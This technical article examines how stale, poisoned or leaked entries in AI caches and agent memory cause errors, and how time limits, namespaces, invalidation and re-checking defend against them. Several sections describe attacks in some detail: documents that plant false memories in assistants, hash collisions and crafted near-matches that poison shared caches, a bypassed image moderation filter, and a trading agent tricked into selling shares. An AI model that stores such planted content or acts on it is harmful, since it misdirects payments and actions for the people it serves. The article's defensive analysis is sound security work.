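# Expiry, isolation, invalidation and re-checking as defences against stale or manipulated AI memory

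## What AI systems keep between requests, and how it goes wrong

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and agents (assistants that also use tools and carry out tasks), computes each reply from its training and the text sent with the request. The model keeps nothing afterwards, but the software around it stores intermediate computation, finished answers, the conversation so far, and notes about users and their work. When a later request seems to need one of these items, the software gives it to the model or sends it directly to the user. An *entry* is any stored item that a later request may reuse.

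Reuse makes replies cheaper and faster, and lets an assistant continue last week's work. But a mistake can also persist after the request that produced it. An entry can go out of date, an attacker can plant one, and a correct entry can reach someone who should never have seen it. Engineers limit the damage by setting time limits, restricting who and what may read an entry, processing requests afresh, withdrawing bad entries and checking doubtful ones more strictly. Databases and web caches have long had counterparts to most of these controls. AI systems differ from these older systems in that they often look up entries by similarity, and many entries are prose, which a model may treat as fact or even as an instruction.

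### Four kinds of stored context

| | What it stores | What finds an entry | What reuse saves | Who normally shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Internal computation for the opening part of a prompt | An exact match of that opening | Processing the same text again | Requests from one organisation |
| Semantic cache | Finished answers, filed under their questions | A similar enough question | The whole model call | All users of an application, unless the operator partitions it |
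| Conversation history | Messages, tool calls and their results | The conversation's own identity | Repeating what someone already said | The participants in one conversation |
| Long-term memory | Facts, preferences, rules and procedures from earlier sessions | Relevance to the present request, usually by similarity | Relearning them | One user, sometimes a team or a group of agents |

A model reads its prompt, the text it receives, as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes key-value (KV) states, numbers it refers back to while processing later tokens. Two prompts with the same opening need the same states for that opening, so a prefix cache stores them for reuse. According to its *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, splits each prompt into blocks and finds stored states by each block's hash,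 a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Changing an early word therefore changes the hash of its block and every later block, so the stored states for those blocks can't be reused. vLLM reuses only full blocks, so with blocks of four tokens, a request that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses the states for eight.

On its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to cache a prefix for 30 minutes and, on most of them, a tenth of the ordinary price to read it back. At those rates, ten requests with the same prefix cost 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, instead of 10 times. Caching can also cut the delay before the first word of a reply by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shares these caches between organisations. On some platforms,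 Anthropic also separates them by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, according to its *Prompt caching*.

With a prefix cache, the model still writes a new reply each time, and Anthropic states that the reply is the same as it would be without the cache. If a prompt contains an outdated rule, the problem is in the prompt, and once someone edits the rule, the old cache entry no longer matches. Prefix caches matter here mainly because users may share them and because they use hashes to check whether texts match. Some programs used hashes weak enough for an attacker to create two different texts with the same hash.

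A semantic cache stores whole answers and reuses them when a new request is similar in meaning to an earlier one. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, give the example of "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials", which share no wording but need the same answer. They cite studies in which about a third of web searches and chatbot queries repeat or resemble earlier ones. An exact-match cache misses most of these. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), a test of 500 prompts on a cache of finished outputs found no exact matches with earlier prompts, but 38.7% matched by similarity. *Cache Me, Catch You*, a security study of caching in AI services by Wu, Ying and colleagues, reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all offer or recommend semantic caches. When a request matches, the system returns the stored answer without running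 the model, which saves computation but also means that no model reviews the old answer before the user gets it.

Applications don't need to search conversation history, because they send the earlier messages with each new one. They usually use a prefix cache to avoid reprocessing those messages, so by the third request in Anthropic's example, the model processes only the latest reply and the new question. The whole history still reaches the model each time, including any false statement from ten turns earlier. When the history grows too long, some systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction, which may omit conditions or doubts that were in the original messages.

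Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) does not by itself carry anything into the next session. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), a study of the drawbacks of memory defences when nobody is attacking, describes how long-term memory usually works. After each turn of a conversation, an extraction step selects what, if anything, to remember and writes it to a database that software can search by similarity. For each question, the system fetches the most similar records and adds them to the model's context. Bhowmik's test system fetched ten, with no minimum similarity score. A system built this way fetches the full number even when the database holds nothing useful, so weakly related records routinely reach the model.

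### How similarity decides what comes back

Semantic caches and most long-term memories depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A specialised model produces these lists so that texts with related meanings get similar ones. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a semantic cache stores the answer to "Do refunds under $500 need approval?" with the question's embedding, (0.8, 0.6). The system compares a new question with the stored one by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For vectors scaled to length 1, this is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

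| New question | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sign-off needed for a $200 refund? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Do refunds over $500 need approval? | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.768 + 0.168 | 0.936 |
| How do I add a supplier's bank account? | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.768 − 0.168 | 0.60 |

The operator sets a similarity threshold, τ. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives the standard rule, in which the cache returns the stored answer if the score is at least τ (a *hit*), and otherwise the system calls the model and stores the new result. The *hit rate* is the share of requests that the cache answers. With τ at 0.90, the first question correctly gets the stored answer. The second question gets it too, which is a mistake because a rule about refunds under $500 doesn't cover larger ones. Raising τ to 0.95 prevents that mistake, while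 lowering it to 0.55 makes the supplier question a hit as well.

*Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) tested caches at a similarity threshold of 0.55, using the small embedding model MiniLM. On two collections of real questions, the hit rate was between 51% and 60%. A language model then judged whether a correct answer to the old question would also correctly and completely answer the new one, and it accepted only 2.1% to 3.9% of the sampled hits. These figures do not describe a well-tuned cache, because the threshold was very loose, exact repeats had been removed beforehand, and no human checked the verdicts. But tightening the threshold may not be enough. Among the closest tenth of matches in a set of chatbot prompts, the judge still accepted only 8.9%, because many long prompts shared a template and differed only in the few words that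 mattered.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one embedding model to another. Under a second model in the same study, random pairs of questions had average similarity scores between 0.69 and 0.76, so with a threshold of 0.55 the cache reported a hit for every request. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a similar failure in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. When tested on synthetic prompts that never repeated, every cached answer GPTCache returned was wrong.

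In this kind of false hit, the error is in the match, and the entry itself may be fine. The failures below can occur even when the match is perfect.

### Three ways an entry can fail

Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions, issues refunds and pays suppliers, and its long-term memory contains two bad entries. The first is the rule "refunds under $500 need no approval", which the finance department wrote but has since replaced with a rule that every refund needs approval. The second lists a fraudster's bank account as belonging to one of the company's suppliers. The fraudster got this entry into memory a few days ago through a document the assistant read.

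The refund rule is a *stale entry*, meaning it was correct when written but no longer is. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a memory as stale when the current record on the same question withdraws what the memory states. The memory's link to its source remains correct even then, because the finance department did write that rule.

Memory entries can become stale without an attacker, simply because facts change. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, built a test store of personal facts, such as the time of a regular meeting, and revised most of them. When the store did not treat revisions as replacing earlier values, 70.3% of 1,200 prompts contained an old value, usually next to the current one. Ordinary facts change less often, so the rate in everyday use should be lower.

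Some entries go stale without anyone replacing them. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *TRACE* system decides which memories an agent may use when it returns to a team's work, give the example of a train recommendation after the destination has changed. No later message mentions the train, so a search for explicit corrections will not reveal that the recommendation is no longer useful.

The supplier record is a *poisoned entry*, one that an attacker planted or caused the system to write. Bhowmik notes that retrieval ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy, so a well-worded planted record can rank as high as a genuine one. The attacker needs to succeed only once because, as Lin and colleagues stress, a poisoned memory can come back in any number of later sessions.

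In the third failure, an accurate, current and honestly written entry reaches the wrong user. For example, a manager might ask the company's assistant to remember a colleague's salary, and the assistant might later include the figure in an answer to someone else. Lin and colleagues describe experiments with simulated users in which this happened because the system searched everyone's entries as one pool.

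An AI system can also give the right user a fact about the wrong person, an error that is easy to confuse with leakage between users. In Deng and Sinchaisri's example, a user types "the standup with Alex is at" and the memory supplies the meeting time of a different Alex. Separating users' memories does not prevent this, since both Alexes may belong in the same user's store. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning and its repair, distinguishes memory attached to the wrong entity from outdated memory and from memory whose source lacks authority.

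### Why each failure needs its own test

A system can defend against planted records by checking their *provenance*, the record of where each entry came from. This would probably stop the supplier account, if the system recorded that the text came from an outside document, but not the refund rule. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes this argument by comparing six families of poisoning attack with an organisation's own revoked policy. In all six, an attacker writes the content, so checking its origin can expose it. The revoked policy comes from the organisation, so it passes every provenance check. Even a cryptographic signature made at the time of writing remains valid, since it proves who wrote the rule, not whether the rule still holds. The paper's remedy is to test a record's validity when the system reads it. One of its scenarios is close to the refund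 case, with a revoked policy that let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000.

A freshness test fails in the opposite direction. The planted account is only a few days old, so a 30-day age limit lets it through for most of a month. Looking for a newer record that replaces it also fails, because nobody corrects an entry they don't know exists. Xiong and colleagues keep authorisation, time validity, applicability to the task and provenance as four separate gates, partly so that a recent but unauthorised record cannot pass as fresh. They also warn against judging validity by age, since an old constraint may still apply. For example, the company's rule on signing contracts may still be in force after ten years, while its refund rule could have gone out of date the day after finance wrote it.

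The salary figure passes both tests, and only a check on whether the reader is authorised to see it would stop it. Lin and colleagues call this requirement *principal-scoped retrieval*, meaning that a search may return only entries the person or agent asking is authorised to see. The purpose of the request also matters. They note that a former policy can be the right entry to show an auditor who asks about last year's rule, but the wrong one to use for a refund today.

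Provenance is also hard to establish. In several of the attacks that Shen and colleagues list, the agent itself writes the entry, although the attacker authored the content. A check that records only which program wrote the entry will approve it, because that program is the company's own assistant. Summaries make origins harder to trace, and Lin and colleagues note that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. Even an entry from a trustworthy source can be wrong. If the real supplier mistypes its account number in a genuine letter, the record can pass checks for provenance, freshness and audience, and the company will still send the payment to the wrong account.

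### Where a defence can act

Bhowmik distinguishes three points. A write-time defence screens content before the system stores it. A read-time defence filters entries on their way into the model's context. An act-time defence checks an entry just before the agent uses it to do something, such as paying an invoice. (Lin and colleagues divide a memory's life more finely, into six phases that include storage, sharing and forgetting.)

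Different evidence is available when a memory is written and when it is read. In Bhowmik's set-up, the write-time screen checked each turn of conversation once, using the full turn and its speaker. The read-time filter received only a short extracted sentence without its context, and checked it again at every retrieval. The supplier account is therefore easier to catch at write time, while the document that carried it is still available. The refund rule was correct when it was stored, so no write-time screen could have caught it. The salary figure needs a label naming its audience at write time and a comparison of that label with the person asking at read time.

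The act stage is the last chance to catch an error, and perhaps the most valuable one for payments. An employee who phones the supplier on a known number before the first payment to a new account stops the fraud even if every earlier check has failed. A semantic cache that answers questions directly usually offers no such chance, because it sends the stored answer as soon as it finds a match.

Few AI systems do much to check a memory between storing it and using it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes a validation step that would check whether a record is authoritative and current before it becomes active. The survey counts 87 works that touch on this step, most only implicitly, by filtering retrieval results, and concludes that almost no system enforces it.

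The controls themselves are these:

- A time limit, or time-to-live (TTL), is the period after which the system may no longer use an entry.
- Isolation divides a cache or memory into namespaces, partitions whose entries only requests from the same partition can reuse.
- Limits on memory access determine which records a given task may read, and which of those it may act on.
- A fresh run processes a request without cached answers, earlier conversation or long-term memory.
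- Invalidation withdraws an entry before its time limit, either by deleting it or by *soft revocation*, which marks it invalid and keeps it in the store.
- Withdrawal of derived entries extends invalidation to the summaries, plans and conclusions that the system produced from the invalid entry.
- Re-checking sends cases in the *grey zone*, the band of scores where a cheap check is too uncertain, to a stricter check.

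All of these defences can also block or withhold a legitimate entry by mistake, which is called a *false quarantine*. For example, the assistant might refuse to use the real supplier's account, leaving a genuine invoice unpaid.

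## Time limits on stored entries

A time limit can be applied without knowing what is wrong with an entry. The software records when it stored the entry and stops using it once the TTL, here called T, has passed. This takes little computation, but it discards good entries along with bad ones. The idea is old in computing. Records in the Domain Name System, which turns website names into numerical addresses, carry a TTL. In 1989 Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed *leases* for cached files, under which a server could not change a file during a fixed term without first getting approval from the machines that held copies.

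### What restarts the clock

A *fixed* clock starts when the system writes an entry, and reads don't affect it. A *sliding* clock restarts at every read, so the entry expires only after going unread for T. In AI memory, a *lease* extends an entry only after the system has confirmed against the source that the entry still holds. Under *trust decay*, which has no single deadline, the system lowers an entry's trust score as the entry ages and ignores the entry once the score falls below a threshold.

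Memory in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, works much like a lease. Each remembered fact about a codebase cites the lines of code that support it, and GitHub instructs the agent to read those lines before relying on the fact (GitHub, 2026). If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should store a corrected version. If the code matches the memory and the memory was useful, the agent should store it again, which refreshes its timestamp.

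GitHub tested this by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that agents caught and corrected them in every case. A false memory that cites a misleading comment, perhaps one the attacker also wrote, would be harder to catch, and GitHub describes no such test. A lease also needs a source to check, which users' personal preferences lack. Copilot remembers those too, and the model can only judge whether they still seem to apply.

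### How short the limit should be

Suppose the company's semantic cache holds the answer to "Do refunds under $500 need approval?" On average, staff ask this r times an hour and the correct answer changes c times an hour. Both are Poisson processes, meaning that events occur at random and the time since the last one does not affect when the next will come. The cache uses a fixed clock, so the entry expires T hours after it is stored.

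The first question after an entry expires goes to the model, and the cache stores the new answer. During the next T hours, rT more questions arrive on average, and the cache answers them all. So out of every 1 + rT questions, rT are hits:

hit rate = rT / (1 + rT)

An answer of age a is still correct if nothing has changed since the model wrote it, which has probability e^(−ca). Hits fall evenly across all ages from 0 to T, and averaging over those ages gives the share of hits that are out of date:

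stale share of hits = 1 − (1 − e^(−cT)) / (cT)

With ten questions an hour and one change every ten hours on average (r = 10, c = 0.1), the results are:

| TTL | Hit rate | Stale share of hits | Model calls per hour | Stale answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 62.5% | 0.8% | 3.75 | 0.05 |
| 1 hour | 91% | 4.8% | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 24 hours | 99.6% | 62% | 0.04 | 6.2 |

Shortening the limit from an hour to ten minutes removes almost nine-tenths of the stale answers but roughly quadruples model calls. Lengthening it to a day avoids less than one model call an hour and makes most of the hits wrong. Once rT is well above 1, a longer limit avoids few additional misses, while staleness keeps growing.

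For short limits the stale share is close to cT/2, because the average hit is half a TTL old. An operator who will accept 1% stale hits can therefore set T to about 0.02/c, which is 12 minutes here. But operators rarely know c, and it differs between entries. The company's ten-year-old rule on signing contracts, for example, could have a limit of months. Changes also tend to come on known dates. If finance announces a new refund rule for 1 January, it makes sense to clear the old answer that morning, whatever its TTL.

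### Why a sliding clock can run for months

With a sliding clock, the entry expires only when a gap longer than T separates two questions. For random questions, the probability that any one gap is that long is e^(−rT). At ten questions an hour and a one-hour limit, this is about 1 in 22,000. The cache therefore serves the entry e^(rT) − 1 times on average before it expires, and at r questions an hour, that takes

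expected lifetime = (e^(rT) − 1) / r

which comes to 2,203 hours, or about 92 days, for an entry with a nominal limit of one hour. If the correct answer changes every ten hours on average, more than 99% of those hits are stale. The growth is exponential in r, so at one question an hour the same entry would last only 1.7 hours on average. A sliding clock thus removes the entries that hardly anyone reads and keeps the popular ones, whose errors reach the most people.

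Agent memory has the same problem over longer periods. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, reading an entry resets its timer by default, and an entry returned by a search counts as read. One of LangChain's example configurations sets the limit to 10,080 minutes, or seven days. If searches return a memory once a day on average, at random times, the formula gives an expected lifetime of about three years. LangChain presents the setting as a way to remove stale data, but it will do little to remove a stale memory in regular use. If the refresh on reads is switched off, only a new write resets the timer. An operator who wants to keep popular entries in a cache can instead add a maximum age to the sliding limit.

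### Limits in current products

The documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud, GitHub and LangChain gives these limits:

| Store | Limit | What extends it | What the limit serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prefix cache | 5 minutes, or 1 hour at a higher price | Each use | Cost |
| OpenAI, prefix cache, GPT-5.6 onwards | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price | A read guarantees 30 more minutes, but never restarts the 12 hours | Cost |
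| OpenAI, prefix cache, older models | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes and at most 1 hour, or up to 24 hours | Use, within the maximum | Cost; privacy in the shorter setting |
| Google Cloud, automatic prefix cache | At most 24 hours from creation | Nothing | Cost and privacy |
| Google Cloud, prefix cache the customer creates | 60 minutes by default, no maximum | The customer | Cost |
| Google Cloud, Memory Bank for agents | Set by the operator | An update to the memory | The operator's choice |
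| GitHub, Copilot Memory | 28 days without use | Use after a successful check | Freshness |
| LangChain, LangGraph store | Set by the operator | Reads (by default) and writes | Freshness |

For prefix caches, choosing a time limit is mostly a matter of comparing costs. OpenAI charges 2.5 times the ordinary input price to write a prefix for 12 hours, twice its 30-minute rate. At its usual read price, three requests sent an hour apart cost 2.7 times the price of processing the prefix once with the 12-hour option, 3 times without caching, and 3.75 times with the 30-minute option. The 30-minute option costs the most because each request has to write the prefix again. Anthropic's five-minute limit runs from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes, the user has about one minute to send the next message before the cache expires. Restarting the time limit on each use doesn't make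 answers stale here, since prefix caches don't store answers.

Many of these limits are minimums, so a customer who needs data deleted by a certain time has to check the terms. OpenAI may keep an entry longer than the customer asked, and it warns in its documentation that the 12-hour setting is not a deletion deadline. Older OpenAI models that offer both the shorter setting and the 24-hour one default to the shorter for organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement and to 24 hours for all others. Anthropic deletes entries promptly, though not immediately, after their minimum lifetime, and keeps the cached computation only in working memory. Google's 24-hour limit is a maximum, and customers can turn the automatic cache off.

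A time limit in a memory product may not cover all the stored data. Google keeps revisions in Memory Bank for 365 days by default, so an operator who shortens the limit on memories for privacy reasons should check the limit on revisions too. In LangGraph, a new rule to delete old conversation threads applies only to threads created afterwards, so an operator who turns it on after an attack needs to clear the existing threads separately.

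Time limits on stored entries mostly serve purposes other than security, although a short limit gives an outsider less time to probe a shared cache for other people's prompts.

### Whether expiry contains a planted entry

If the company's assistant discards every memory after 30 days, the fraudster's bank account should receive misdirected payments for at most 30 days. A fixed clock also limits how often the system serves a planted entry, to an average of rT times. In the refund cache with a one-hour limit, that is ten times, compared with about 22,000 with a sliding clock. These limits hold if reads do not renew the entry, the attacker cannot write it again, and nothing derived from it survives.

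Reading an entry sometimes renews it by default, as in LangGraph. Updating an entry can also renew it. In Memory Bank, any update restarts the full TTL, so changing the supplier's postal address could keep the false account number beside it stored for longer.

An attacker can often plant a bad entry again after it expires. The fraudster's document may stay in a shared folder, where the assistant reads it next month and stores the account again. In a semantic cache, whoever asks first after an entry expires determines the new one. If an attacker who can plant a bad answer asks *a* times an hour, and honest users ask *r* times, the attacker refills the cache in *a*/(*a* + *r*) of cases, regardless of the time limit. If the attacker asks once an hour and honest users ask ten times, about 9% of answers from the cache will be bad over the long run, whether the limit is ten minutes or a day. This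 is because a shorter limit removes each bad entry sooner but also lets new ones in more often.

Derived entries are the remaining gap, because a payment schedule that the assistant drew up from the false record still contains the account number after the record expires. Even when all three assumptions hold, a TTL limits how long the company is exposed but not how much it loses, because one large invoice paid on the second day may be all the fraudster wanted.

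In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a memory planted in one conversation takes effect in a later one. The attacker controls a document or web page that the assistant reads, but cannot access the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. The document gets the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a standing wish to upload exported files to a certain address.

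The researchers made 700 test cases by pairing false memories with documents from 15 sources, including news, legal filings and code, and tested six models on them. They then placed 400 of the false memories among genuine ones and opened new conversations without the document, half on a related subject and half on an unrelated one. The table gives the range across the six models when the assistant decides what to store and a separate model selects which memories to fetch.

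| | Memories about preferences and beliefs | Memories aimed at an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stored the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| System fetched it in a related conversation | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| System fetched it in an unrelated conversation | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Once fetched, it changed behaviour in a related conversation | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Once fetched, it changed behaviour in an unrelated conversation | 0–6% | 6–17% |
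| Whole attack succeeded, related conversation | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| Whole attack succeeded, unrelated conversation | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The models differ most in what they store. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the memories aimed at agent actions, while GPT-5.4 stored 97%. But when the researchers tried some of the successful attacks by hand on the public websites, ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases.

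In these experiments, a planted memory lies dormant until another conversation, so the success rates don't measure the effect of days or weeks passing. They do suggest that a TTL would protect users if related subjects seldom come up, because a planted memory does most of its damage when one does. If the company pays the supplier at random times, once a month on average, the chance of at least one payment within a seven-day limit is 1 − e^(−7/30), or 21%, compared with 63% for a limit of 30 days.

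A sliding clock would lose even this benefit, because every fetch restarts it, whether or not the memory has any effect. The system fetched memories aimed at agent actions in 13% to 18% of unrelated conversations, where they rarely changed anything. An employee who has seven unrelated conversations a day would renew such a memory about once a day, keeping it for around three years under the seven-day limit in LangGraph's example.

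A time limit protects better if the attacker has trouble writing the memory again. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested defences at the writing stage. A plain instruction not to form memories from outside documents did little on most models, and GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs. An instruction refined by an automated search cut the rate to 6.2% or less on every model. Attacks adapted to the new instruction then raised it to 64.6% on the open model Kimi K2.6, although Claude and Gemini stayed at zero.

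Some memory systems decide what to forget by importance, which is a poor substitute for a time limit. *MemPoison* (2026) planted entries and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, during which the memory system merged, updated and forgot entries. The attack's success rate stayed high throughout, partly because an attacker can word a planted memory so that it seems important.

### Trust that fades with age

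A TTL treats an entry as fully usable one minute and useless the next. Trust decay replaces that step with a slope. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, gives an explicit formula for a memory called Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. If nothing confirms the fact for a time t, the probability of a value v becomes

p_t(v) = λ^t · p_0(v) + (1 − λ^t) / n

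where p_0(v) is the starting probability, n is the number of possible values and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the belief fades. Suppose Nous is 95% sure that small refunds need no approval, the only alternative is that they do, and λ is 0.9 per day. After a week without confirmation the 95% has fallen to 72%, and after 30 days to 52%.

The outdated value's probability never falls below 50%, though. The formula moves every value towards the same probability, so the outdated value remains the most probable no matter how much time passes. Decay lowers the system's confidence in the old rule but doesn't supply the new one. It helps if the assistant declines to act below some level of confidence, or if newer evidence arrives, which can then outweigh the old value more easily. False evidence can also outweigh it more easily. Singh's tests never triggered the decay, and the paper draws no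 conclusion about whether it works.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with time-based decay for an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The researchers' attacks were meant to make the agent remember that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. The defence gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, based on a model's assessment of the generated program code, a comparison with the known correct answer, and a search for dangerous code and typical poisoning phrases. When the agent later looks for examples to follow, the defence lowers each score according to the entry's age and leaves out entries below the threshold. The researchers expected attacks to succeed less often over time, as the trust scores of poisoned entries fell.

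The paper does not give a formula or a rate for this decay. A simple version would halve the score every h days, so an entry with starting score s would fall below the threshold θ after h · log₂(s/θ) days. With a 30-day half-life and a threshold of 0.5, an entry that starts at 1.0 lasts 30 days and one that starts at 0.6 lasts about 8. This kind of decay amounts to a fixed TTL whose length depends on the starting score, so a planted entry that the system trusts completely gets the longest limit.

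Neither run tested whether poisoned memories fade over time. The team ran 101 poisoned queries against two models that are now old, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each model also did the scoring in its own run. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, with scores no higher than 0.4, so the memory stayed empty and there was nothing to decay. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. A simulated check at retrieval, with the threshold at 0.5, removed none of them because no score had dropped far enough.

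Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a defence needs a carefully calibrated threshold. That may be right for the GPT-4o-mini run, where a lower threshold might have let in some useful memories. Calibration would not have helped the other run, because every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less and every accepted entry, including the 54 poisoned ones, scored 1.0. Any threshold between those figures would accept the same entries. The problem was the scoring, even though its inputs included the correct answers, which a working hospital system would not have.

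Their attack experiments also suggest that expiry has a drawback. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With six genuine entries in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded about 7% of the time, because the agent tended to retrieve the genuine entries instead of the planted ones. A TTL that deletes old genuine records could therefore make the next planted record more effective. The team did not test this, and the experiment used only one pair of patients, but the result is a reason to avoid limits so short that the store is often nearly empty.

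If the starting score matters this much, it should depend on something the attacker cannot write. Singh found that a model estimating reliability from wording gave confidently phrased false statements an average score of 0.96, and hedged ones 0.25. Nous instead caps each statement's trust at a level set by the channel it came through. In a simulation with a cap of 0.2 on the attacker's channel, 50 false statements failed to overturn a belief that rested on four trusted ones. But true corrections can also arrive through poorly trusted channels, and with a cap of 0.3 on those channels, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. The cap also fails if the attacker can pass a statement through a trusted tool, unless the system tracks where the tool's content came from.

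Decay also weakens warnings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulates agents that rate one another after each job, with ratings that fade over time. A faulty agent gets little work after its bad ratings, so nothing renews them. As they fade, other agents begin to choose it again, and they mark it down only after it fails again. A note in the company's memory that a bank account belongs to a fraudster would fade in the same way, possibly before the fraudster's next attempt. Such warnings therefore need a much longer time limit than ordinary entries, or no limit at all.

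## Keeping one user's cached entries from reaching another

Isolation limits who can reuse a cached entry. Expiry applies equally to all users, so it can't prevent an employee from seeing a colleague's salary before the entry expires, and a single viewing is enough to cause harm. To isolate entries, the operator gives each user, team or customer a namespace and includes it in the *cache key*, the value the software uses to store and look up an entry. A request then retrieves an entry only if the content matches and the request comes from the same namespace.

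In their study of AI caches, Wu, Ying and colleagues write the key as

k = H(S(d, m), id)

Here d is the input, such as a prompt or an image, and m is its metadata, such as the image's dimensions. S turns both into a string of bytes, id identifies the user or customer, and H computes the key. They set four design rules:

- *Sound serialisation*: two inputs may turn into the same bytes only if they mean the same thing.
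- *Namespace separation*: different users or customers get different keys, even for identical inputs.
- *Collision-resistant hashing*: the chance that two different strings of bytes share a key is negligible.
- *Safe retrieval*: the cache returns an entry only for an exact or similar match that also obeys the other rules.

A weak hash can undo namespace separation. If the user's identifier is just one of the hash's inputs, an attacker who can produce collisions may find a text that, when hashed with the attacker's own identifier, gives the same key as an entry in the victim's namespace. Storing the owner in a separate field and checking that it exactly matches the requesting user avoids this.

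### Faults in serving frameworks

vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy and rtp-llm, all programs for running models, built their prefix-cache keys with hashes designed for speed rather than security. Wu, Ying and colleagues found a collision in vLLM in about 30 minutes on two ordinary processor cores, which cost about five cents. The collision made the model use the stored computation for one text when the prompt contained another.

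vLLM's image cache hashed an image's pixels but not its dimensions or colour palette, so two images that look nothing alike could share an entry. In one test, a moderation system that was supposed to block photos of dogs let one through, because the cache already held a distorted, unrecognisable version of the same photo.

At its default similarity threshold of 0.8, the open-source semantic cache GPTCache returned planted answers to 66% of test questions on average.

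Six projects confirmed the faults, and three of them had adopted fixes by the time the study appeared:

| Framework | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Optional random number in the prefix hash, and later an optional cryptographic hash, SHA-256 | An attacker can't prepare collisions in advance; with SHA-256, finding one is infeasible |
| vLLM | Image dimensions and a standard colour format in the image key | Images that look different get different keys |
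| AIBrix | Random number in the prefix hash | An attacker can't prepare collisions in advance |
| GPTCache | Optional review of each hit by a language model | In the study's test, planted answers reached 27% of questions instead of 66% |

SHA-256 takes about ten times as long to compute as vLLM's old hash, but that adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most a millisecond for a prompt of 5,000 tokens. GPTCache's review adds much more, between 0.2 and 3 seconds per hit, which can use up much of the time the cache was meant to save.

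None of these changes separates users. They make false matches rarer, and the operator still has to supply the namespace.

### Why similarity keys invite collisions

Changing one bit of a cryptographic hash's input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of 50%, so an attacker can't work gradually towards a chosen key. A semantic cache instead needs similar questions to have similar embeddings, so that rewording a question doesn't change which entry it finds. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that the property that produces these hits also allows collisions. An attacker can write a text that means something quite different from a user's question but has a similar enough embedding to match it.

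They also prove a lower bound on wrong hits. Let s be the share of all queries that a cached answer suits, and h the share for which the cache returns it. Then

wrong share of hits ≥ 1 − s/h

If the answer suits 2% of queries but the cache returns it for 3%, a third of the hits are wrong even if they include every query the answer suits. If they include only half of those queries, two-thirds of the hits are wrong.

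The bound comes from simple counting and applies to any cache, so it doesn't show that an attacker can cause wrong hits at will. It is also of little use for strict caches. If the operator raises the threshold until the cache returns the answer for only 1% of queries, the bound drops below zero, although some hits may still be wrong.

The evidence for deliberate collisions comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues planted a malicious entry for each of 50 ordinary questions and checked whether the question retrieved it. On GPTCache with a threshold of 0.8, this worked for 83% to 87% of questions, depending on the variant of the attack. On the semantic caches from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, it worked for 78% to 88%. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user who asked about market news got a stored reply containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, and the agent placed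 the order.

A short time limit (TTL) on cached entries is a weak defence against an attacker who can test candidates on their own copy of the cache. It does slow the variant of the attack that tests every candidate on the real cache. The attacker can't clear that cache, so each attempt has to wait until the previous entry expires. Zhang and colleagues consider this too slow for large-scale use. A faster variant tests candidates on the attacker's copy, built with a public embedding model, and sends only promising ones to the real cache. Its hit rate on GPTCache was 83%, compared with 87% for the slow variant.

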